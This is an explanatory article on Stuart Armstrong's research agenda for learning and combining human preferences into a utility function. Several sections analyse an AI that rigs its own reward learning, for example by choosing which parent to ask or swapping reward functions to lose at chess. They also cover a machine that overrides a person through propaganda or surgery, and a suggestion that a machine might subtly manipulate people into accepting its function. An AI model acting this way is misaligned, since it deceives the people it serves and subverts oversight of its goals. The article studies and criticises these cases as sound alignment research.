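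Sotala proposed that values are concepts that the brain has learned to associate with reward, and that the pleasant or unpleasant feelings attached to these concepts partly encode the values. Wanting and liking depend on distinct processes in the brain, and one can occur without the other. Sotala based his definition on liking, because wanting without liking seemed closer to compulsion. Armstrong looks for comparisons instead. Someone who judges that it is better to have a pension, but feels little about pensions, has a preference by Armstrong's definition and perhaps no value by Sotala's, and even a perfect brain scan would not show which definition to use.

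Armstrong also acknowledges a conflict with some versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. A machine that looked up Alice's response to every situation in a table would behave exactly as she does but contain no models, so by Armstrong's definition it would have no preferences. Functionalists who think only inputs and outputs matter must disagree, but those who also care about how internal states affect one another need not, because the table has no such states.

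### Partial preferences

The basic unit of the 2019 agenda is the partial preference, a preference inside a person's mental model that compares situations along one dimension and holds the rest fixed. Armstrong's examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, not wanting to go down an alley for fear of being mugged, and thinking something is much worse with witnesses around. Each partial preference has a weight representing its strength.

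Armstrong gives a formal version in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. A mental model contains variables, and a thought fixes some of them and leaves the others open. His example is a person thinking about four friends. The variables record who is sleeping with whom, and what a third friend believes about it. The person then judges one set of possibilities, $S_1$, against another, $S_2$:

$$J(S_1, S_2) = -J(S_2, S_1)$$

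The judgement $J$ is positive if the person prefers $S_1$, and its size is the preference's weight. Someone who values honesty might judge it worse for the third friend to believe a lie than to know the truth. $J$ is undefined for most pairs of situations, because the person has never compared them. Armstrong admits that the weight is hard to define, though the method needs only the weights of preferences relative to one another.

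This definition separates the two readings of Alice's walk to the doughnut shop. If she wants the cafe but gives in at the shop door, then at home she pictures the evening and judges dinner at the cafe to be better. If she is a doughnut lover who plans well, she makes the opposite judgement at home. Her mental models therefore differ between the two readings, even though her walk is the same. In the first reading, she also makes a second judgement at the shop door, in favour of the doughnut. Armstrong's method records both judgements and deals with the conflict later, when it combines preferences.

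He does not count reflexes as preferences, although he does count a person's attitude to their own reflexes. It is less clear whether gut feelings count. We fear touching fire and are content to, but many people who fear flying wish they did not. People on a roller coaster know they are safe and do not want crippling fear, yet they would be disappointed to feel no fear at all.

### What a thought refers to

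The poker programs were easy to interpret because their variables had helpful names. Suppose the number in the second program is Alice's estimate of Bob's chance of winning. Then calling when the number is below one half means Alice is trying to win money, even though the code is unchanged. So even with the code, we can't tell a goal from its opposite unless we know what each variable refers to. Working this out is called symbol grounding, and for a brain it has to be done without variable names.

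In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong suggests working out what a variable represents from how it behaves. Suppose Bob bets confidently and then reveals a strong hand, and the program afterwards sets the variable lower whenever he looks confident. If the variable also rises when Alice has better cards, it makes much more sense as her chance of winning than as his.

Armstrong tests the idea on a harder case from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to a card. Bob gives the clue "Aquatic" for "Dolphin", but Alice picks "New York" because her model of how Bob associates words rates it closest to the clue. Her model gets worse with every round, and her choices are consistent with trying to lose. But if the faulty part belongs to a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, he says we can reasonably describe her as trying to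 understand Bob and failing.

The general method is to test whether knowing the state of an internal variable helps us predict something in the outside world. If it does, we have evidence that the variable refers to that thing. The match need not be exact. Each concept usually comes with a set of other concepts, which Armstrong calls its web of connotations. People who want "natural" food, for example, often assume that it is healthy, traditional and non-polluting. As long as these properties occur together, it hardly matters which of them the person's internal variable tracks. It does matter when they no longer occur together, and Armstrong later worked on that problem under the name of concept extrapolation.

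A careless observer could also find meaningless matches. Suppose we record Alice's brain on 20 evenings and note whether she was hungry. A random yes-or-no feature of the recordings has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching her hunger on all 20. If we search through a billion features, we should expect about a thousand to match by luck. Armstrong calls this symbol grounding overfitting, and warns against internal variables that are too complicated or too specific. More data can expose this error, since a lucky match will probably fail within a few more evenings, whereas a degenerate planner-reward pair will keep predicting Alice's behaviour perfectly.

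Grounding by correlation works best for familiar things. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that he values the existence of positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. He did not see how standard machine learning could extend his preference to such cases. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, and said that the difficulty was one of symbol grounding. That classification is correct, but it doesn't make the problem easier. In ordinary life, "conscious" goes together with having a face, a voice and a brain, but these features are little help in judging whether a computer or an alien is conscious. Dai suggested working out what people are doing when they reason philosophically about such questions, and perhaps teaching that to a machine.

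A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* raised a related worry, that a machine working from a person's models would have the same limits as those models. Armstrong answered with the example of a person who thinks they should help anyone who is drowning. He expects this belief to break down further into wanting the swimmer to be saved and wanting credit for saving them. A machine could then help the person make the rescue or, failing that, rescue the swimmer by a method the person had never heard of. He thinks the preference is strong in clear cases like this one and weaker in cases less like drowning.

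### Asking without changing the answer

At any moment, a person is using very few of their mental models. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea is not thinking about their taste in music, though they could describe it at once if asked. Asking questions can bring out these preferences, but enough questions can also lead a person to almost any conclusion.

Armstrong therefore limits the basic data to one-step hypotheticals. These are short questions, or other brief prompts such as an email, that bring out a preference without leading the person far from their present state of mind. The person only has to think, not reply. Each question has to be the first of its kind within some short period, perhaps a week, so that earlier questions don't influence the person's reaction. It can still be about something new, such as what rights a tribe of Neanderthals should have if someone discovered one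 today, and the person's first reaction would count.

A machine would have to estimate the full set of a person's answers to hypothetical questions, because nobody could put millions of questions to the same person in the same week, each as if it were the first. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day (morning, midday or evening) and with whether the questioner mentions that the violin is handmade. In practice, one or two questions would change how the person felt about the violin. Armstrong suggests that a machine could learn the general pattern of variation from how the person values other things, and use it to correct the single answer it has.

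A commenter asked why we should distrust the later answers rather than the first one, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. Longer thought can correct mistakes, but it can also let whoever is choosing the questions steer the person's answers. Armstrong's rule guards against this steering but gives up some of the corrections. However, if a person already wants to be guided by good arguments, that is a meta-preference (a preference about which preferences to have), and his method counts it too.

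Even short hypothetical questions can create the preferences they are supposed to find. Asked about this, Armstrong replied that they would reveal some preferences and force a choice in other cases. He expected some answers to contradict one another, but thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he said that values that change, conflict or yield to manipulation are relatively easy to deal with, but that missing values are harder. Suppose a dubious politician wins an election and begins to rule in an authoritarian way. People know that they should resist tyranny and that they should put up with election results they dislike, but this case has features of both, and many people have no preference about it yet.

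People can also be wrong about their own future tastes. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, Armstrong considers someone who wants apples today and expects to want apples tomorrow, but will want oranges. If asked today what they will want tomorrow, they will give the wrong answer. He calls this a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time, though doing so is in tension with the reason for keeping the questions short.

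### What a machine gains by changing the person

Another reason to keep questions short applies when the questioner is a machine that will later act on the answers. The machine may do better by making the person easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a mild form of this, in which an advertising system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they really like the products.

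In another appendix, a machine makes a single choice between leaving a person alone and overriding them through propaganda, drugs or even brain surgery. If it overrides them, it picks a new reward function $R^a$, which they then pursue perfectly. The initial assumption is that the person would otherwise have pursued their own reward function $R$ perfectly.

The machine is unsure what to make of an overridden person. Most probably they still want what $R$ describes and have lost control of their behaviour. But there is a small probability $\epsilon$ that, once changed, what they really want is $R^a$. The expected values are then

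$$\text{leave alone: } V_R^* \qquad\qquad \text{override: } \epsilon\, V_{R^a}^* + (1-\epsilon)\, V_R^{\pi^a}$$

where $\pi^a$ is the overridden person's behaviour. To take some invented numbers, suppose that the person's own goals are difficult, so that the best they can achieve is worth 10. A much easier goal would bring them 100, and while they pursued it their life would still be worth 6 by their original standard. If $\epsilon$ is 5 per cent, overriding them is worth $0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 6 = 10.7$. The machine goes ahead, although it is 95 per cent sure that it is harming them. At 4 per cent, it would leave them alone.

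Since the machine can choose any $R^a$, it will find a tempting one if one exists. It also can't do worse than leaving the person alone, because it can pick $R$ itself as the new goal. That choice gives exactly the same value if the person makes no mistakes, and strictly more if they do. By this calculation, a machine that knew Alice wanted the cafe should rewire her so that she never again gave in at the shop door.

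Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person where their behaviour has high regret as measured by $R$. They point out that the definition has no natural zero, so a machine that merely failed to make Alice perfectly rational would also count as overriding her. They also say their formalism does not capture ideas like mental integrity and self-determination, which most people would appeal to in refusing the surgery.

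### Learning that the learner can rig

Armstrong had already written about machines that influence their own learning. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between learning new values and following current ones, which gives an agent a reason to manipulate its learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of agents that learn a reward function while acting on it.

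In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of the first parent they ask. Banking is the easier route to reward, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for medicine. Whether the child can cheat depends on what the parents would say.

Suppose first that the parents agree, and the child does not know on which career. Asking either of them then reveals a fact that was settled in advance. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. Formally, the probability of a reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations depends only on what the history reveals about the world $\mu$:

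$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. In an intermediate case, each parent is independently equally likely to give either answer. The child cannot make banking more likely, so the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the "right" career depends on which of them the child asks.

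An agent can have reason to rig its learning process even when rigging carries a penalty. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whatever the career. A child who knows both answers will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 that comes from asking the father. Yet the penalty makes asking her the worse choice for a future banker and for a future doctor alike. An agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent do this.

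Being unriggable is not enough, though. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its reward when its side loses, and losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

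Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the reward function to something the agent cannot affect. Telling an agent to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago is safe in this respect. If the envelope will be filled an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. Telling the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on is also safe, because a forged note contains no information about that reward.

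A simulation compared the two kinds of agent in a small grid with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1, and the father stood closer than the mother. The standard agent stayed undecided until it met a parent, then adopted whatever that parent told it. The counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given if it had gone straight to her.

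| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but still walks over to her, because banking becomes its official goal only when it hears her answer. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids them, remains undecided and takes the money. The third row is weaker evidence because the researchers scored both agents by the mother's answer, which is the counterfactual agent's own standard. Using the father's answer would have reversed the ranking.

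One-step hypotheticals fit this remedy well, because nothing a machine does on Tuesday can change what Alice would have said to a first question last Monday. But Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. Also, a machine that defers to what a parent would have said needs a working definition of "parent" and "asking", so the remedy cannot protect it until someone has solved enough of the symbol grounding problem.

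### Whether the models are there to read

One commenter on the agenda doubted that preferences are in the person at all. The commenter argued that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified description, which belongs to whoever is modelling them. On this view, once a designer has chosen a description and a way of learning from it, there are no "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong suggested saying instead that people have no actual *consistent* preferences, and that the machine looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

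This reply does not really answer the objection, but Armstrong can accept much of the objection. He has never claimed to discover which mental events should be called preferences. He does need some descriptions of what goes on in Alice's head when she pictures the cafe to be better than others, and some will surely predict her thoughts and answers more accurately.

The commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* raised a more specific difficulty. When Alice thinks about Bob, her brain contains a model of him, including his likes and dislikes. A machine that collected every judgement it found in her head would attribute Bob's tastes to her. To avoid this, someone has to define which models are hers, and the commenter thought that would take far better cognitive science than anyone had. Even so, the commenter was more optimistic about this approach to learning values than about any other.

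They also predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not read such models from a brain, either now or in ten years. Armstrong conceded that he had been glib about neuroscience, and that for the moment it belonged mainly to the "science fiction superpowers" end of the range of methods. In the 2019 agenda, reading the models directly still depended on a future brain scanner much more powerful than existing ones. Yet on the podcast Armstrong called identifying people's internal models the most important part of the project, because it defines the pieces from which everything else is built.

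Without such a scanner, a machine would have to rely on indirect evidence, mostly what people say and do. Armstrong claims that the definition still helps, because it explains when that evidence fails. If someone falsely says they don't want a promotion, their statement is misleading because it differs from the judgement in their own model. A machine that uses this definition can look for other situations in which people have reasons to say something they do not think, including ones its designers never listed.

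## Combining partial preferences into one utility function

Estimating Alice's answers to every one-step hypothetical would give a machine millions of small comparisons. Many would contradict one another, and most would concern only familiar situations. Armstrong's 2019 agenda describes a procedure for combining them into $U_H$, a single utility function for a human $H$ that scores every possible course of events. He wanted an adequate function rather than an elegant one, because making it elegant might mean losing things the person cares about.

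$U_H$ has to depend on Alice's own state and on what has happened so far, as well as on the present state of the outside world. She may want to be an honourable friend, which depends mostly on her own behaviour, or not to speak ill of the dead, which depends on who has died.

### From familiar cases to all cases

The machine starts by grouping partial preferences whose concepts have similar connotations. It then extends each group into a full preference, which compares all possible worlds by a single criterion. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft everywhere. That full preference would not rank one world above another if they differed only in their music.

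Armstrong expected ordinary machine learning to handle this step, with its usual problems. For example, an overfitted function could match every judgement Alice has made and be useless for new ones. Her own concepts may help to group her preferences. If she would like to be free of bias, she has some idea of what a bias is, and the machine can use that idea to sort her other preferences.

The choice of concept matters more as situations become stranger. In the discussion of *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a detailed, sympathetic critique, the critic compares two people who look after their bodies, one to be healthy and the other to preserve their organs as they are. Today they would make much the same choices, but if technology allowed it, the first might happily become a cyborg and the second would refuse.

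The machine also corrects for false beliefs. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected. If they are wrong, the machine keeps their preferences for happiness and respect but steers them away from dating that person. It also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because the person's concepts may not apply there.

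Next, the machine puts the preferences on a common scale, either by a fixed rule or by using the person's own judgements about trade-offs. Then it adds them up by weight. Armstrong expected this to produce compromises, since few preferences are exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

Armstrong compares the process to a spreadsheet that Jacob Falkovich used to find a life partner. Falkovich divided his goal into subgoals, compared candidates two at a time on each one, and turned the comparisons into scores. In Armstrong's version, the machine also has to find the subgoals.

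### Fitting one scale to many comparisons

Armstrong's *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* describes a flaw in his earlier method, simple addition. Suppose someone prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, all with a weight of 1. Each comparison adds half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser, so A and B tie at 1, even though the person prefers A to B. If the person also preferred B to some sixth outcome, B would score higher than A.

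His replacement treats each comparison as a request for a certain distance between two outcomes. If preference $i$ ranks $H_i$ above $G_i$ with weight $w_i$, the ideal gap between their utilities is $w_i$. When every preference compares just two outcomes, the method chooses the $U$ that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\Big[w_i - \big(U(H_i) - U(G_i)\big)\Big]^2$$

Armstrong calls this quantity energy, and we can picture each comparison as a spring whose natural length and stiffness are both $w_i$. The method is weighted least squares. For a preference that ranks several outcomes, the formula averages the squared error over that preference's comparisons. In the example with five outcomes, A now scores 2/3 more than B, B scores 2/3 more than C, and D and E each score 1 less than B.

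The method can also handle loops. Suppose Alice prefers the cafe to a doughnut by 3, a doughnut to cooking at home by 1, and cooking at home to the cafe by 1, because the cafe is expensive. No set of scores can satisfy all three judgements. If we fix the score for cooking at zero, the best fit is

$$U(\text{cafe}) = \tfrac{8}{7}, \qquad U(\text{cooking}) = 0, \qquad U(\text{doughnut}) = -\tfrac{8}{7}$$

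The formula preserves Alice's strong judgement and reverses both weak ones. This is surprising, because the order cafe, doughnut, cooking would contradict only one of her judgements. But that order would put the cafe 4 above cooking when she wanted it 1 below, and the formula penalises the size of errors, not the number of judgements it overturns.

Each weight sets both the size of the gap and the importance of getting the gap right. Armstrong says that these usually go together in people, but not always. Someone may be completely certain that they prefer a slightly larger slice of cake, yet the formula gives this judgement little importance.

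Some groups of outcomes have no chain of comparisons connecting them. For example, someone might compare holidays with each other and laws with each other, but never a holiday with a law. The formula doesn't determine how such groups score relative to each other, so Armstrong gives every group the same average score. When a commenter on *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* asked why, Armstrong answered that we have no information to tell the groups apart.

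The averages depend on how finely someone describes the world. Suppose a group contains one good outcome and one bad one, whose scores differ by 2 and must average zero, so they score 1 and −1. If we split the bad outcome into four nearly identical versions, the average stays at zero only if the good outcome scores 1.6 and each bad one −0.4. The bad outcome now scores higher relative to everything outside the group, although Alice's opinion of it has not changed.

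A commenter on *categorial preferences and utility functions* raised this problem of "virtual copies". We can merge the copies if a person is exactly indifferent between them, but even a tiny preference keeps them separate. A reader commenting on *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* worked through a case where trivial copies reverse the ranking of two worlds, and concluded that descriptions need about the same level of detail everywhere. Armstrong replied that each partial preference should represent a single mental model, and that one with stronger and weaker parts should count as two. This helps with unequal strengths, but someone still has to decide when two descriptions refer to different worlds.

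### Preferences about preferences

Once the ordinary preferences have weights, the machine combines the meta-preferences by the same method and uses the result to raise or lower those weights. Higher-level preferences do not automatically override lower-level ones. For example, a vague wish to follow some formal standard of behaviour need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

Suppose Alice would rather not think about money when she chooses dinner, and that this wish is strong enough to remove her preference for cooking over the cafe from the loop. The scores can now match her two remaining judgements exactly, with the cafe 3 above the doughnut and the doughnut 1 above cooking, so cooking drops from second place to last.

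When two judgements directly oppose each other, as in Alice's lapse at the shop door, the formula subtracts one weight from the other. If she prefers the cafe by 3 when she thinks about it at home, and the doughnut by 4 when she imagines standing at the door, then $U_H$ favours the doughnut by 1. If she also has a meta-preference of weight 2 against giving in to cravings, the doughnut's weight falls from 4 to 2 and $U_H$ favours the cafe by 1.

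Whether the machine helps Alice eat at the cafe depends on how strong her craving is compared with her plan and her disapproval of cravings. Somebody has to choose how to compare these strengths, and that choice is a normative assumption that can determine the answer.

Some meta-preferences concern the procedure itself. A philosopher might want higher-order preferences to count for more, or simple ones to get extra weight. Armstrong combines these meta-preferences using the standard method, then uses the result to change how the procedure treats all lower-level preferences. He allows "give simple preferences extra weight", which changes the procedure, but not "$U_H$ should be simple", which dictates its result.

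The standard method has to come first because preferences about procedure can reinforce themselves. The preference "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so a rule that favoured simple preferences would strengthen it, which would in turn strengthen the rule. Armstrong prevents this loop by starting from a fixed method and letting each level affect only the levels below it.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* expresses the least confidence in this part. It argues that people often recommend principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine followed them, so each additional level of meta-reasoning makes the outcome less trustworthy. Armstrong can reply that the weights stop a badly considered principle from taking over, but they do so only if the person holds that principle weakly.

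### When a sum is the wrong way to combine

Armstrong separates preferences about the world from identity preferences, which concern what kind of person someone is. Wanting to understand black holes oneself is an identity preference, while wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world. He thinks identity preferences may be more fragile, meaning that a large gain elsewhere does not make up for losing one.

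A sum always allows such an exchange. Suppose one life scores 1 for being a good friend and 9 for comfort, and another scores 4 for each. The sums are 10 and 8, so the comfortable life wins. Taking the lower of the two scores reverses the result. Armstrong suggests a smoothed minimum, which avoids a sharp switch from one preference to the other:

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\big(e^{-\lambda V_1} + e^{-\lambda V_2}\big)$$

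$V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two scores, and a larger $\lambda$ brings the result closer to the ordinary minimum. With $\lambda = 1$, the comfortable life gets about 1.0 and the balanced one about 3.3.

A minimum needs more information than a sum. Adding 10 to every friendship score would not change which life has the higher sum, but it would make comfort the lower score in both lives. The comfortable life would then win under the minimum too. The machine therefore needs a natural zero for each preference, and Armstrong suggests using the person's own idea of the status quo. He would ultimately let the person's mental exchange rate between preferences decide how to combine them, which might make a separate rule for identity unnecessary.

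### The robot that sorts eggs and cubes

Armstrong tested the procedure on an invented case in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot stands in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt that carries blue eggs, called bleggs, and red cubes, called rubes. It can pick up objects and put them in a bin or on the floor. Anything that reaches the right-hand end of the belt leaves the room permanently. The robot has the following preferences, with the weights averaged over many ways of asking about them.

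| Preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Correct bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | none |
| Staying put over moving one step right on the belt | 1 | 1 |

The weights for rubes are slightly inconsistent. The correct bin is 12 better than the floor and the floor is 12 better than the wrong bin, but the correct bin is only 20 better than the wrong one, not 24. With the floor at zero, the energy formula gives 10.46 for putting a rube in the correct bin and −10.46 for the wrong one. For bleggs, it gives 8.60 and −8.60.

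Armstrong made each of the robot's preferences about bins and the floor 3 points weaker for bleggs than for rubes. The preference for the floor over the belt has a weight of only 2 for rubes, so he dropped it for bleggs, where it would have been negative. Without it, nothing connects a blegg on the belt to a blegg anywhere else, so the rule about equal averages applies. The four positions on the belt score 2, 1, 0 and −1 from left to right, and leaving the room scores −2.

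Armstrong called these values odd. Common sense suggests 0, −1, −2 and −3 on the belt and −4 for leaving. The robot has never preferred the belt to the floor, yet the formula values a blegg at the left-hand end of the belt 2 points above one on the floor. Armstrong noted that this would rarely affect the robot's behaviour, since it can lift objects off the belt at any time before they leave. The method assigns definite numbers where preferences are missing, and the final function does not show which numbers came from the robot's preferences and which from the rule about averages.

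The robot then gets two meta-preferences. One, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving bins should matter. This removes both belt preferences, since their weights are 2 and 1. The other, with a weight of 1, is that the robot should treat rubes and bleggs alike. It moves every remaining weight one point towards equality, and the scores for correct sorting become about 9.84 and 9.22. With a weight of 1.5, this meta-preference would have made the two scores equal.

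Finally, the robot has a preference about the procedure, which is to reduce each weight by the amount its answers typically varied. Applying this preference in full gives scores of 9 and 8.40. Armstrong mixes these scores with the previous ones, in proportions that depend on the strength of that preference relative to a default weight for the standard method. The designer has to choose the default because the robot cannot supply it.

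Removing the belt values had a drawback, despite its apparent success. Later in the example, strange objects appear on the belt. Some float, some glow, and none looks much like a rube or a blegg. The robot can press a button to stop them coming. If its only preferences are about the bins, it can ignore the objects and has no reason to press the button. If it still had the belt preferences, it would have a reason to avoid losing anything that might count as a rube.

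Armstrong gives a formula for how much a cautious robot might then value the button. With the original weights, this is up to about 3.2 points for an object that is half rube and half blegg. So the meta-preference that tidied up the ugly values also removed the robot's reason for caution.

The example tests the later steps better than the earlier ones. Armstrong had looked for a real machine-learning agent with several overlapping models he could inspect, but had found none. He also assumed that machine learning would classify the random variation in the robot's answers as noise, and that the robot's words already referred to the right things. Working through the example made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

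One commenter worried that an algorithm built on people's answers would copy the errors in them. People find it hard to use a consistent scale for things that differ in value by several orders of magnitude, and they don't notice that they are being inconsistent. The problem of the unknown planner therefore also applies to people's reports of their own preferences.

### Why Armstrong wants a utility function

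Armstrong does not think people have utility functions. He wants to construct one because he thinks a utility function is more likely than other kinds of goal to survive when an agent can change itself. He expects human preferences to become stable before long, as people gain the power to modify themselves, and he thinks it is better to start with an adequate stable goal than to let an unstable one drift until it happens to settle. A utility function is also easier to transfer between agents or situations, which was already a reason for inferring rewards in ordinary IRL.

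Armstrong says that the procedure constructs the utility function $U_H$ rather than discovering it. Some moral realists, who believe that moral facts hold regardless of what anyone wants, think a correct function already exists. Armstrong objects that none of them has an effective method for finding it. A designer who assumed it existed could mistake the procedure's arbitrary choices for discoveries.

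Wei Dai thought this made the plan depend too heavily on one view of ethics. If the true moral theory is to maximise total happiness, and Armstrong's procedure devotes only a small share of the universe's resources to that goal, the outcome would be terrible by the true theory's standard. Dai also pointed out that different people's meta-preferences would lead to different results, which can't all be right if moral realism is true.

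Armstrong answered that he would defer to a specific moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but that he found realism less coherent the more he worked on the problem. He also thought that strong evidence for realism could enter the procedure, since people who learned of it would change what they wanted. That may work for people who care about being right, but the evidence wouldn't change $U_H$ for someone who doesn't.

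### Arbitrary choices and the fear of disaster

Armstrong admits that the procedure contains many arbitrary choices, but he hopes that any reasonable set of them will give an acceptable result. One reason is that $U_H$ includes all of a person's preferences, including general ones such as not wanting everyone to die. If a bad extrapolation from preferences about pain and autonomy favoured killing everyone, this general preference would count against it. Another is that he expects the future to contain enormous resources, so satisfying even a minor preference will usually take little away from the others.

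This protection depends on the weights. Armstrong gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, which would include a preference against everyone dying. His slight penalty for extreme situations that are hard to evaluate should help, but a designer would probably still have to make sure that the general rule about unfamiliar cases did not weaken the most important judgements.

Armstrong argues that $U_H$ could be a disaster even though it is supposed to represent what the person wants, because some concerns do not fit the format of partial preferences. For example, people may fear a world that looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but is secretly terrible. He would formalise a few such concerns and check the finished function against them, and he would run the procedure in complicated artificial environments first. His greatest fear was that the procedure would become a series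 of patches that ended only when he could not think of any more.

Armstrong also argues that a poor approximation of $U_H$ would still be fairly safe. For example, a machine could end all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful and people want to avoid pain. We can easily see that most people would hate this, and Armstrong says that a very intelligent machine would see it too and so avoid it. A function could therefore differ greatly from $U_H$ by most formal measures and still rule out nearly every outcome that we would recognise as terrible.

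A reader objected that Armstrong seemed to be describing a procedure that produces a function and then hands it to a machine, so the machine's intelligence couldn't improve the function. Armstrong replied that the machine would instead receive the definition of $U_H$, along with valid ways of approximating it, and would use its intelligence to approximate it well. The reader asked how to give a machine such an instruction, and how we could be confident that the definition captures what we care about. Armstrong outlined an answer to each question and said that both needed more research.

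This reply makes the argument coherent but moves most of the difficulty into the definition. A machine that understands that people dread loneliness will act on this only if its instructions give that fact weight. Maximising any approximation is also dangerous, because the highest-scoring options tend to include those that the approximation overrates. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Armstrong mentions an argument that properly allowing for uncertainty removes the problem, and acknowledges that others dispute it.

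### Preferences that resist the procedure

The agenda lists several cases it does not solve. One is the self-referential preference, such as "all simple meta-preferences should count for less", which is itself a simple meta-preference. Armstrong thought that theories of reasoning under logical uncertainty could probably deal with outright paradoxes. In the meantime, his rule that meta-preferences can refer only to lower levels excludes self-referential preferences.

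Armstrong was more worried that nearly everyone would be inclined to say no if a machine told them "this is what you really prefer". They might object to having the answer imposed on them even if they had no complaint about its content. He expected people's other preferences to stop the machine from forcibly rewriting them. He also passed on Tim Genewein's suggestion to involve the person in constructing the function, so that they would be more willing to accept it.

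Armstrong then went further and suggested that, if we were confident that $U_H$ was safe, we might want the machine to subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A commenter asked why the machine shouldn't let people object and change the function, since they would have more reason to rebel if they found out about the manipulation. The commenter's proposal fits the rest of the agenda better. Armstrong limits the data to one-step hypotheticals because a machine can lead people to endorse almost anything, so an endorsement obtained by manipulation would be no evidence that the function was right.

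Moral growth is difficult for a different reason. $U_H$ represents a person's preferences at about one time, and because it is stable, it does not change as the person's morals develop. Armstrong could average over a longer period, but that would leave more room for drift and manipulation, and a shorter period would give passing urges too much influence.

Some kinds of growth are still possible. A person who wants to be an anarchist if anarchism makes people flourish can learn that it does, without any change in their deeper values. Society can also improve if everyone's preferences count about equally. Armstrong considered adding a control that would make people gradually less selfish, but thought this was a cheat, since they would already know how their values would end up. Genuine openness to change means accepting some outcomes that are worse by one's present values, and he did not settle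 how to include it.

Armstrong accepts that the procedure can preserve bigotry. It removes or qualifies preferences that rest on factual mistakes, so "trees can think, so we must protect them" becomes "if trees could think, we should protect them". It does not remove cruelty from someone who is well informed, and Armstrong says that if someone is evil, their $U_H$ will be evil too.

The agenda does not cover the later step of combining many people's utility functions. *Combining individual preference utility functions* notes that a simple sum might give a majority too much power over everyone else. We could ignore all preferences about other people, but then nobody's wish for others to have human rights would count. The paper considers a compromise that ignores only preferences for other people's suffering. This would still allow punishment that deters crime or satisfies a victim, but not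 punishment for the sake of abstract justice.

The boundary is hard to draw. Wanting high status is nearly the same as wanting others to have lower status, but only the second sounds malicious. Armstrong thought most people might agree to such a rule in a negotiation, since they tend to care more about running their own lives than controlling other people's. Applying it would still override some of the preferences that the procedure was meant to preserve.

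### Whether the target is right

A single function can represent someone's preferences exactly only if those preferences meet certain conditions. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) gives the classical ones. The person must be able to compare every pair of options, the comparisons must contain no loops, and the preferences must be continuous, so that no consideration is infinitely more important than another. Gérard Debreu proved that such preferences correspond to a utility function.

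Alice's preferences about dinner form a loop, and the sorting robot's preferences leave some options uncompared, so each breaks one of the conditions. Someone who would not betray a friend for any amount of money breaks the last condition. A weighted sum gives their loyalty a finite weight, so a large enough payment will outweigh it. The smoothed minimum makes such exchanges harder, but only if the designer knows in advance which preferences need protection.

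*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises the whole approach of aligning machines with preferences, arguing that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values. Knowing that Alice prefers keeping a promise to breaking it doesn't tell us whether she thinks of this as honesty, prudence or kindness, which would lead her to different choices in new cases. Armstrong's method is less exposed to this criticism than methods based only on choices, because it takes preferences from people's mental models and uses the connotations of the concepts in them. But its final step reduces everything to a number, which discards those concepts.

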